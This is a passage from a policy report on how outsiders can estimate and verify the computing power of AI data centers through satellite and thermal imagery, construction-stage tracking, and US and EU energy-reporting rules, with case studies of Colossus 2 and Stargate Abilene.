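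The company also describes the image as near-real-time, though it was probably about two years old. SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. SatVu has since launched a second satellite, and Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that the company released images of energy sites in May 2026.

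The resolution an analyst needs depends on what they are trying to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that a 10 MW data center has a footprint of roughly 2,000 square meters. At 3.5 m per pixel, that building covers about 160 pixels, enough to show whether it is warm and which side the heat comes from. At 100 m per pixel, it would cover a fifth of one pixel, and its heat would be mixed with that of its surroundings. Even at 3.5 m, one of Omaha's large tower fans covers only about two pixels, and a chiller's smaller fans could not be distinguished from one another.

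Each of SatVu's images covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of Texas would take more than 40,000 of them. Thermal imaging at this resolution is therefore better for checking known sites than for finding new ones. It also measures temperature, so to estimate power an analyst would need to know the airflow through the equipment and the weather at the time.

Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50 MW building in Vineland that was due to start up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. An ordinary photograph would have shown the same units and could have led an analyst to count all 50 MW as operational. But drones need access to the airspace, and a government that wants to hide something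 can refuse it.

Heat does not reveal a site's purpose either. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop. That could separate data centers from offices, but bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

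### Shared, small and hidden sites

Many large sites do work other than AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW, of which about 500 MW is for AI. Counting all of that power as AI would roughly double the estimate. Shared electrical equipment causes a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that a planned Stargate data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on the grid through a substation already connected to a Foxconn plant, so the substation's size is a poor guide to the data center's power.

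Small sites lack the features that make large ones recognizable. A 10 MW data center, which holds about 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look unusual on a building of its size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

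The best evidence for a 10 MW limit is a single test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program could detect a site drawing 6 MW, the power needed to reach the European threshold in 100 days.

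A government that wanted to hide a larger site could build underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes data centers in mines or excavated caverns, with their own power supply and construction disguised as mining. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, and damping could hide the vibrations. The paper also describes underwater sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents as technically possible but very hard to run, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Thermal imaging would probably find these sites only in very shallow or calm water. Monitoring the few factories and ships that can build and connect them would work better.

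Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats satellite and infrared images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Chip records can also put a rough limit on how much computing could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could reduce the remainder to about a million chips, enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 each.

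## Following a site's construction stage by stage

Large AI sites start operating long before they are complete. A gigawatt site is usually a row of similar buildings, and the owner fills each one with chips as soon as it has power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the first of Stargate Abilene's eight buildings opened in September 2025 and the last two around November 2026. Waiting to finish the whole campus would have left the first building and its chips, worth about $3.9 billion, idle for 13 months.

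A site's power supply also grows in stages. When Abilene's first building opened, the site had a working 200 MW substation, but crews were still building its 1 GW substation. Announcements usually give only the finished site's capacity, so an analyst needs a dated capacity estimate for each stage to know what an owner could train this year.

### What an outsider can date

The Federation of American Scientists lists a sequence of stages that analysts can follow in satellite images: site clearing, data hall layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. The table adapts that list to the stages that matter most for estimating power.

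| Stage | Main evidence for the date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Free satellite images | The developer is spending money on the site |
| Foundations and steel | Sharper images | The size and number of buildings |
| Roof | Free satellite images | First operation may be about five months away |
| Substation | Images, utility statements | How much power the grid connection can supply |
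| Cooling equipment | Sharp images | How much IT power the building can support |
| On-site generators | Images, air permits | How much power the site can have without the grid |
| Energization | Company statements, thermal images from drones | Servers can start work |
| Full capacity | Company statements, images of the last buildings | The limit on the finished site's computing |

According to Epoch AI, free satellite images arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting, while sharper ones are sporadic. Energization is the hardest stage to put a date on because little changes outside the building. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. It allows more time if power or cooling equipment is missing. Companies' statements help, but some call a site "operational" when it draws power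 and others when a cluster is running.

Abilene shows how far off an estimated opening date can be. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operating there, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of only two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate, according to its *Changelog*. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a March image, although few cars were parked outside. Epoch AI now dates their opening to late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a press release from the developer, Crusoe, as evidence that they were still offline in June.

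### How long construction takes

Epoch AI records three milestones for each site: the start of construction, first operation, and the date when facility power reaches 1 GW. It reported at the launch of its Hub in November 2025 that sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. First operation comes much earlier than 1 GW, although GlobeSt described this range as the time from construction to operation. Abilene took 16 months to open its first building and about 29 months to reach 1 GW.

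The one-year minimum came from xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months. The site took between 13 and 16 months.

Construction seems to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to examine 138 projects due to open in 2025 and found that typical build times had fallen by five months. Large sites took no longer than small ones. SynMax sells forecasts based on this work, and its medians exclude both extreme delays and the fastest projects.

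### Colossus 2, from land clearing to a gigawatt

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, in Memphis, by date. The last column shows how much training the whole site could do in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization.

| Date | What was visible | IT power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; turbines not fully connected | 0 | 0 |
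| October 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected, battery facility complete | 239 MW | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| April 6, 2026 | First array of large cooling fans running, second half built | 490 MW | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW; third building half roofed | 946 MW | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| February 25, 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

Cleanview reports that the turbines stand at a former power plant in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi, and that medium-voltage lines carry the power to the data center. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

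The October 2025 estimate has good support, since the visible cooling, Musk's posts and the company's S-1 filing all fit a first cluster of about that size. The June 2026 estimate depends more on the company's filing, which describes clusters and an expansion that add up to about 830 MW of server power. Multiplying by 1.14 to include other IT equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI's calculations give about 850 MW based on the cooling and 900 MW based on the generators. Both are 5% to 10% lower, which is a small gap for this method, but the 946 MW figure depends on the expansion having gone as planned.

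The estimate was still 946 MW in Epoch AI's ranking of early November 2026.

Analysts can also check announcements against dated images. In January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite imagery showed only 350 MW of cooling.

### Abilene and the grid

Abilene started on empty land and draws on the Texas grid as well as its own gas plant. Its timeline is much longer.

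| IT power reached | Months after land clearing |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2: 239 MW | 8 |
| Colossus 2: 490 MW | 13 |
| Colossus 2: 946 MW | 15 to 16 |
| Abilene: 103 MW | 16 |
| Abilene: 206 MW | 19 |
| Abilene: 412 MW | 24 |
| Abilene: 618 MW | 27 |
| Abilene: 824 MW | 29 |

xAI's choice of building explains its early lead better than on-site gas does, because Crusoe installed gas turbines too. Crusoe's turbines took 13 months to build, from December 2024 to January 2026, according to Cleanview's reading of satellite images. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought a finished warehouse of about a million square feet, so xAI didn't have to put up a shell for its first cluster.

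New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, was ahead of both. Amazon finished the first 500 MW there in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview. A grid connection can therefore be faster where the utility has capacity available. Completed capacity does not always run steadily. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

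### The Federation of American Scientists' study

Epoch AI's timelines combine images with company statements. The Federation of American Scientists instead used images to check the developer Khazna's announcements about a site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where it plans 20 data halls of 5 MW each. A trained imagery analyst did the study with eight images from free sources, taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

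On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. An image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows large areas without foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

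The opening date also moved. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after breaking ground. By April 2025, it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026. According to the study, this date is realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

In a second case, Colossus 1, the study tested whether an analyst could recognize equipment. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The analyst inferred the same capacity for another substation of similar size, and this estimate matched the utility's later plans. According to the study, photographs from an airplane had revealed 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

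The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. It suggests that images of foundations could reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but doesn't test this. The study covers only two sites, which is too few to show how often the method works. Its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's Hub, so the study is not an independent test of the Hub's methods.

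### How much warning the stages give

Land clearing gave 16 months' warning of Abilene's first building but less than eight months' warning of the first cluster at Colossus 2. Colossus 1, which occupies a disused factory, gave even less warning. It powered up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to Cleanview. By then it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

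Permits and suppliers' records can give earlier warning. Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before Stargate's public announcement and about 13 months before the first building opened. In 2025, SemiAnalysis used figures from Solaris, a listed company that supplies turbines to xAI, to estimate that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of its orders. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had enough generation for about 900 MW of IT power, so the orders indicated the expansion's size better than its timing.

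In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when each site would reach 1 GW of facility power. Those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026, according to Cleanview |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

Each of the three sites was late by roughly two to four months. Forecasts this close are useful for oversight, though all three sites were well documented and already far along in construction. Longer-range forecasts have changed more. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. It now projects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

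Even the November date for Abilene is partly a forecast. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly like Building 3 in September 2025, seven months before Building 3 opened. That interval assumes Building 3 opened in April, but Epoch AI's own timeline now lists late May, so by the same reasoning Building 8 would open in late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log, nevertheless lists the rise to 824 MW on November 1 as "buildout progress".

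SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes a larger test. In September 2025, an industry database listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, as due online by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that came online on time, and another 5.3 GW came from projects added to the database after September. (SynMax gives the combined total as 10 GW, slightly less than the sum.) Images helped to identify the least realistic dates. Of the 12 projects with a reported date earlier than SynMax thought possible, 11 were late. However, the projects averaged about 65 MW, and a gigawatt site is much less likely to go unnoticed until its last nine months.

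Analysts disagree about how common delays are. The research firm Sightline Climate found that more than a quarter of 110 projects due in 2025 were late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), and it expects delays at 30% to 50% of the large projects due in 2026 (Latitude Media, 2026). In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue that such figures include speculative announcements that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their forecast for the sites that large cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells that forecast, and the article doesn't include the site-level data needed to check it.

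Two accounts of a planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, suggest that forecasts should give little weight to an announcement until construction begins. In August 2025, SynMax pointed out that the 1.4 GW site, due for delivery in the second half of 2026, had no visible land clearing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no IT power online there in July 2026.

### Attaching legal duties to the stages

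A law or treaty could attach duties to the same stages. A developer might have to notify a regulator when it applies for a permit, declare its chips at energization, and admit inspectors before the site reaches full capacity. The Federation of American Scientists more modestly recommends that US states and civil society groups compare images with permits and company claims, and that international organizations use imagery to help verify future AI agreements, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safeguards. These recommendations would help outsiders check whether an owner had met its duties, but they don't set duties for each stage.

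Abilene's history shows what such a scheme would need. A notice filed with the gas-plant application would have given a regulator about 13 months' warning before the first building opened. The notice would have needed to name Crusoe as developer, Oracle as owner of the chips and OpenAI as user, since an air permit alone needn't identify all three. The law would also have to define energization, for example as the first day servers receive power from any source, including generators behind the meter. The owner would have to file a new declaration for each building, because the first building accounted for only an eighth of the final capacity.

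Inspecting a site just before it reaches full capacity would be far too late. Abilene's first building has an estimated 127,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it could have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days, more than a year before the last building opened. A site's planned capacity can also change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then dropped the plan, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. An owner could also avoid inspection by leaving the last building unfinished. It would be more useful to inspect when a site has installed a set amount of computing capacity.

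Delays and cancellations would fill a regulator's files with sites that won't open soon. Nearly 600 projects were due to open in 2026, but SynMax considers only about 200 likely to do so. Plans also change after the first application. At Stargate's New Mexico site, the developers applied for gas turbines in November 2025, then withdrew the applications in April 2026 and proposed fuel cells instead, Knuhtsen and colleagues report. Oracle has told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029 because the site still lacks a gas pipeline. The first notice would have been wrong about both the equipment and the date, so owners would need to update their notices, and regulators would need a way to remove notices for cancelled projects.

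Reused buildings are a more serious problem because they can bypass the early triggers. A company that moves into an existing factory may need no permit for a new building, as Colossus 1's short warning suggests. An operator can also convert a conventional data center to AI use. Epoch AI counted five older buildings and a tent as part of Meta's Prometheus AI site, then removed them in April 2026 after an industry expert said the older buildings didn't hold the AI chips and the tent wasn't for AI. If specialists can misjudge which buildings on a known campus hold AI chips, a regulator can't rely on construction permits to find conversions. It would need a trigger tied to the chips or to a large increase in a building's power.

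A site's user can also change after construction ends. In May 2026, more than a year and a half after Colossus 1 first powered up, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Construction milestones would not have alerted a regulator to the new user, so the rules would also need to require owners to report changes of tenant.

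## Collecting energy figures by law in the United States

The United States has no official count of the electricity its data centers use. The usual national figure, about 176 TWh for 2023, is an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The estimate leaves out cryptocurrency mining and predates all of the gigawatt AI sites.

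Federal agencies are trying to collect energy figures from companies. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics arm, has proposed a yearly survey of data centers. A law signed in December 2026 requires new reporting on data center load, and grid regulators are setting up a register of the largest electricity customers. Officials designed these measures to help plan the grid and inform the dispute over who pays for new power plants and lines. An AI regulator would learn much less from them, because the EIA would publish only totals and no agency has announced plans to count training separately from other work.

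### From bitcoin miners to data centers

The EIA first tried to survey part of the industry in 2024, when it asked cryptocurrency miners about their electricity use. It relied on emergency authority, which lets an agency skip the usual months of public comment. Two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and the survey stopped, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

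The EIA later tried again to survey miners. Utility Dive quoted one response that the "full story" of mining includes its flexibility, meaning miners can cut demand when the grid needs power. Experts told the publication that such services bring in 2% to 10% of a mine's revenue.

The agency has moved more slowly with data centers. The EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies on March 25, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those regions and planned to ask each about at least one site. The pilots could therefore test the questions but not produce a total for any region. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters that the first questions would cover backup power and its fuels. Reliable answers would help outside analysts, who often estimate a site's power from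 its backup generators.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Abbey, dated the same day, in which Warren, a Democrat, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged the EIA to require data centers and other large loads to report every year. They wanted data on hourly, annual and peak electricity use, the prices companies pay, the cost of grid upgrades, and how the energy use of AI servers compares with that of general cloud computing. They also recommended that the EIA publish what it collects. Their main concern was household bills. Three weeks earlier, seven technology companies had signed a pledge to pay for the power their data centers need, and the senators wanted data to check whether the companies were keeping it.

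The senators argued that the EIA needs no new law to do this. Under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, anyone who owns or operates premises engaged in "major energy consumption" must provide any data the administrator requires by regulation or order. It would be hard to argue that a 100 MW data center doesn't fit that description. The claim that the EIA rushed its crypto survey was about how it had used its powers, so a slower process should at least be easier to defend in court.

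The EIA (2026) said in its April 9 reply that it planned to develop a mandatory national survey after evaluating the pilots. The pilots had to be voluntary because the EIA was running them under a general approval for testing questionnaires. Abbey promised a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30. The topics included annual electricity consumption, behind-the-meter generation, cooling, server metrics and power usage effectiveness, which is the ratio of facility power to IT power. The EIA tailored a subset of the questions to each location, so no company would get all of them.

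The senators announced this reply under the headline *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), which overstated what Abbey had said. He had described a current plan and given no date for the national survey. His list also left out hourly use, peak use and the comparison between AI servers and other computing.

### Form EIA-872

The EIA published its proposal for a national survey in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on November 27, 2026 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). The new form, EIA-872, would go to every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year, and intends to start in 2027 with data for 2026.

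The definition covers separate buildings, or clearly marked parts of buildings, that house servers and network equipment, together with their power and cooling systems. A campus also counts if its buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra. Stargate Abilene has eight buildings and shared substations, so it could file as one site.

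The EIA has not yet said publicly whether companies would have to answer the survey, and Voltgrid News found no statement on this in the notice. The April letter makes a mandatory survey likely, and the 1974 law appears to allow one, but the proposal alone creates no legal obligation.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before sending out a new form. Public comments on EIA-872 close on January 26, 2027. The EIA must then submit the form to OMB and allow another 30 days for comments, so approval before spring is unlikely. Until the form has a valid OMB control number, the government can't penalize a company for ignoring it. The EIA (2026) began the same process in May for Form EIA-847, a yearly survey of manufacturers.

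The burden on companies looks small. The EIA estimates 12,200 hours of work a year across all respondents, at $94.94 an hour. That comes to less than nine hours and about $830 per filing, in an industry where the chips in one building can cost billions of dollars. The estimate is provisional, though, because the notice doesn't list the questions, only the topics of energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". The EIA also hasn't published the results of the pilots, according to Voltgrid News, so outsiders can't see how many companies answered or which questions they struggled with.

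The EIA would collect the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish it only in aggregate. That law limits such data to statistical purposes, so an agency investigating a company could not use the company's answers against it.

### Section 2114 and the utilities

Congress has meanwhile passed its own requirement for new reporting on data center load. It is Section 2114 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law mostly about permits for energy projects. The Senate passed the Act in November and the House on December 1 (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

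商傳媒 reports that the Act directs the EIA to change an existing form, EIA-861, to cover computing sites. Electricity distributors already use this form to report their sales and prices each year. If section 2114 uses the form to collect its data, the figures will come from utilities, which know how much power they deliver but not necessarily what their customers use it for. The requirement would also be harder to end than EIA-872, because a future administrator could drop a survey that the agency had chosen to run, but only Congress could repeal a legal duty.

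The Act defines data centers broadly. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a legal analysis of the bill as released on September 30, section 2114 applies to a "data center entity". This is an electricity user, or a group of users at one location, whose primary purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital data. The definition covers AI training, inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not computers that only support another business, such as a factory's own servers. The Senate may have changed details before it voted.

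The wording about groups of users matters at shared sites such as Colossus 2, which three companies use. If they count as one data center entity, a single figure for the group would not show how much electricity any one developer used.

### The 50 MW rules for the grid

Grid regulators need to know about large computing sites because a sudden change in one site's demand can disturb the supply to everyone else. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, found in a January 2026 assessment that the senators cited that ten of the country's 16 grid areas face an elevated or high risk of power shortfalls.

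The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and approves NERC's standards, has backed a register of large loads. According to 商傳媒, utilities must report customers that use 50 MW or more, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. NERC has also asked FERC to approve reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that receive power at 100 kilovolts or more, a voltage typical of transmission lines. These details come from a news summary of another publication's account, so the official texts may contain exceptions it omits.

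Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed a bill for sites above 50 MW. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

The table compares the four measures that are already in force or before an agency.

| Measure | Threshold | Frequency | Items | Who sees the data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Yearly | Energy use and site characteristics; questions still unpublished | The EIA; the public sees totals | Proposed; the EIA said in April that it planned a mandatory survey |
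| Section 2114 | Sites that mainly house computing equipment | Yearly, if it uses Form EIA-861 | Data center load | The EIA; possibly the public, by utility | Law since December 3, 2026; the EIA still has to change its form |
| Large-load register | 50 MW | A standing list | Which customers are large loads | Utilities and grid authorities | Approved by FERC |
| NERC standards for computing loads | 50 MW, at 100 kilovolts or more | A continuing duty | Reliable operation, not energy statistics | Grid authorities | Awaiting FERC's decision |

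### Which sites the thresholds catch

The EIA's 1 MW threshold is low enough for AI oversight. A site with 1 MW of IT power can run about 700 H100s. At 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Newer chips would shorten that time, but a site this small would still be poorly suited to training a frontier model.

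A 50 MW threshold leaves a larger gap. It excludes the 6 MW site that could reach the European threshold in 100 days, as well as some sites that could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A site drawing just under 50 MW and filled with GB200 processors could pass California's threshold in about 75 days, or half that with 8-bit arithmetic. As chips become more efficient, more sites below 50 MW will be able to train models that the California law covers.

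A developer could also avoid the 50 MW rules by splitting its computing between several sites of 40 MW each. The Act's section 2107, on who pays grid costs, guards against this by adding up sites under common ownership and counting phased projects at their expected final size. The 50 MW rules would be harder to avoid if they did the same.

### Training and other work

None of the published plans would show how much of a site's electricity goes to training. Even the senators' request would not have shown this, because a figure for AI servers combines training with inference. The Act mentions training and inference only to define which sites it covers.

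The EIA's pilots included a question about the type of data center, but the usual types reveal little about AI use. *Information is Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites Lawrence Berkeley categories such as internal, colocation and hyperscale, which describe who runs the building and for whom. A colocation facility rents space to other companies, and a hyperscale facility belongs to a very large cloud operator. A frontier training cluster could be in either.

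A yearly figure for training energy would still not show how much compute went into each model. The 100 MW site with H100s uses nearly 150 GWh to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so if its owner reported 150 GWh for training, that could cover one model at California's threshold or twenty much smaller ones. The EIA would also have to define training, because a company could plausibly count the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning as inference.

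A separate figure would still be useful, because it would put an upper limit on estimates of how much training a site could have done. Analysts now have to assume that all of a site's capacity could have gone into one model. If a 100 MW site accurately reported using only 15 GWh for training in a year, it couldn't have trained a model of 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Peak draw and timing

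Annual energy use is a poor substitute for peak draw. Suppose one site draws a steady 60 MW all year, and another draws 90 MW during a 100-day training run and about 49 MW the rest of the time. Both would report about 526 GWh. Asking for peak draw would distinguish them, and hourly readings would also show when the training run began and ended.

An annual total can also understate the size of a site that grows during the year. Stargate Abilene had about 206 MW of IT power at the start of 2026 and was due to reach 824 MW in November. If every building had run at full power from the day it opened, the site's IT power would have averaged roughly 430 MW over the year. Someone with only the annual total could conclude that the site was about half its December size. The EIA could avoid this by also asking for capacity at the end of the year.

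The notice mentions national statistics on electricity demand, so the EIA may ask about peak demand. The grid rules are a more natural source of peak figures, because operators have to plan for the highest load a site can place on the system. But if a register lists only that a site exceeds 50 MW, readers can't tell whether it draws 60 MW or a gigawatt unless the utility also has to report the amount.

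Yearly filing is also slow. The first survey would collect 2026 data in 2027, so a training run in January 2026 would not appear in the figures for at least a year. Abilene's first building alone could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days using 8-bit arithmetic. The developer could have released the model and trained its successor before a regulator saw the electricity figure.

### Power from the site's own generators

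Form EIA-872 could become the best source on behind-the-meter generation. The EIA asked about such generation in the pilots, and site operators know how much their own turbines produce. A question about total consumption from all sources would be enough to include that output.

Utilities' sales figures leave out electricity that data centers generate on site. If section 2114 relies on those figures, it could miss much of the electricity used at Colossus 2, where on-site generators can support about 900 MW of IT power. The EIA could fill this gap by requiring utilities to list on-site generators as well, though utilities would then depend on their customers for the output figures.

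The 50 MW rules could have the same weakness, because a site with no grid connection would have no utility to register it. Power that a site's own turbines supply over medium-voltage lines, as at Colossus 2, may not count toward NERC's 100-kilovolt test either. The IEA expects so much on-site gas power by 2030 that the rules could miss many of the most important sites.

### Who gets to know which site it is

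The EIA would know which site each answer came from, but the confidentiality law prevents it from sharing that with an AI regulator for enforcement. Even a state total could be too revealing to publish if one site accounted for most of it. The law also makes companies more likely to answer fully, since competitors and prosecutors can't use their answers. The senators' proposal to publish the data would have helped outside researchers more, but the industry would probably have resisted it more strongly.

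National totals would still improve estimates of individual sites. Dividing total consumption by total capacity would test Epoch AI's assumption that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. Measured overhead ratios would test the conversion from facility power to IT power. Both figures would be more useful if the EIA reported large AI sites as a separate group, which it could do without identifying anyone if the group were large enough.

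Form EIA-861 could reveal more about individual sites because the EIA publishes many of the form's figures by utility. If it published data center load this way, the figure for a small utility with a single AI campus would in effect be that campus's grid consumption. Whether the EIA will do so depends on how it revises the form.

The large-load register is the only one of these measures whose main purpose is to identify individual customers. But the customer it lists could be a holding company, and may not be the developer training models at the site. A regulator would need legal access to the entries, and would need them to include the chips' owner and main users.

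The EIA can still add questions about peak draw, on-site generation and training before it submits Form EIA-872 for approval. Even with those questions, an AI regulator would not have access to the answers for a particular site unless Congress created a separate reporting duty or required the EIA to collect some items outside the confidentiality law.

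## Reporting duties in the European Union for sites and for models

In the European Union, the Energy Efficiency Directive requires data center operators to report each site's electricity use every year, and the AI Act requires developers to document how much energy a model consumed. A regulator with both figures could start to connect a model to the electricity it used, which none of the American measures attempt. But many sites have not yet reported, and developers are allowed to estimate a model's energy use from the amount of computing instead of measuring it.

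### What each site reports

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details of the site scheme. It applies to data centers whose IT equipment has a rated demand of at least 500 kW, enough for about 350 H100s. Operators first had to file by September 15, 2024, and now file by May 15 each year for the previous calendar year. The figures go into a European database.

| Item | What the operator reports | What the public sees |
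|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, type and municipality | The number of sites in each country |
| Installed IT power | An average over the year | National totals and the spread of site sizes |
| Energy | Yearly totals for the site and for its IT equipment | National totals for whole sites |
| Water | Yearly total | National totals |
| Efficiency | The inputs for ratios such as facility energy to IT energy | National averages |
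| Server capacity | A performance score as of December 31 | Nothing |

Operators must measure energy from every source at the point where it enters the data center. This should include power from a site's own gas turbines, which makes the figures more complete than a utility's sales records.

For AI oversight, the list has large gaps. It omits peak draw, hourly readings and the split between training and inference. Averaging installed power also hides growth, because a site that went from 100 MW to 300 MW halfway through the year would report 200 MW. The server score uses a year-end date, but it comes from SERT, a benchmark for conventional servers, so it gives little information about a cluster whose AI chips do most of the computing.

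The database may not identify the developer, because in a colocation data center the operator files the report and may gather customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

### Who can see the figures

The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees only totals and averages, and averages for a size group are published only if the group contains at least three sites. The top group starts at 10 MW, so it would combine a gigawatt training cluster with sites a hundredth of its size. National totals have no such minimum, so in a small country with one very large site, the published total could come close to that site's consumption.

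Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the confidentiality clause to industry in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*. The Commission's December 2023 draft called for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed the same new article, which appears almost word for word in the final text. The Commission acknowledged using parts of the proposals but said it had always intended to protect business secrets, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

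Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. In May 2026, thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause, according to Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026). Journalists also requested the site figures in all 27 member states, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), and have since taken the dispute to the convention's compliance committee.

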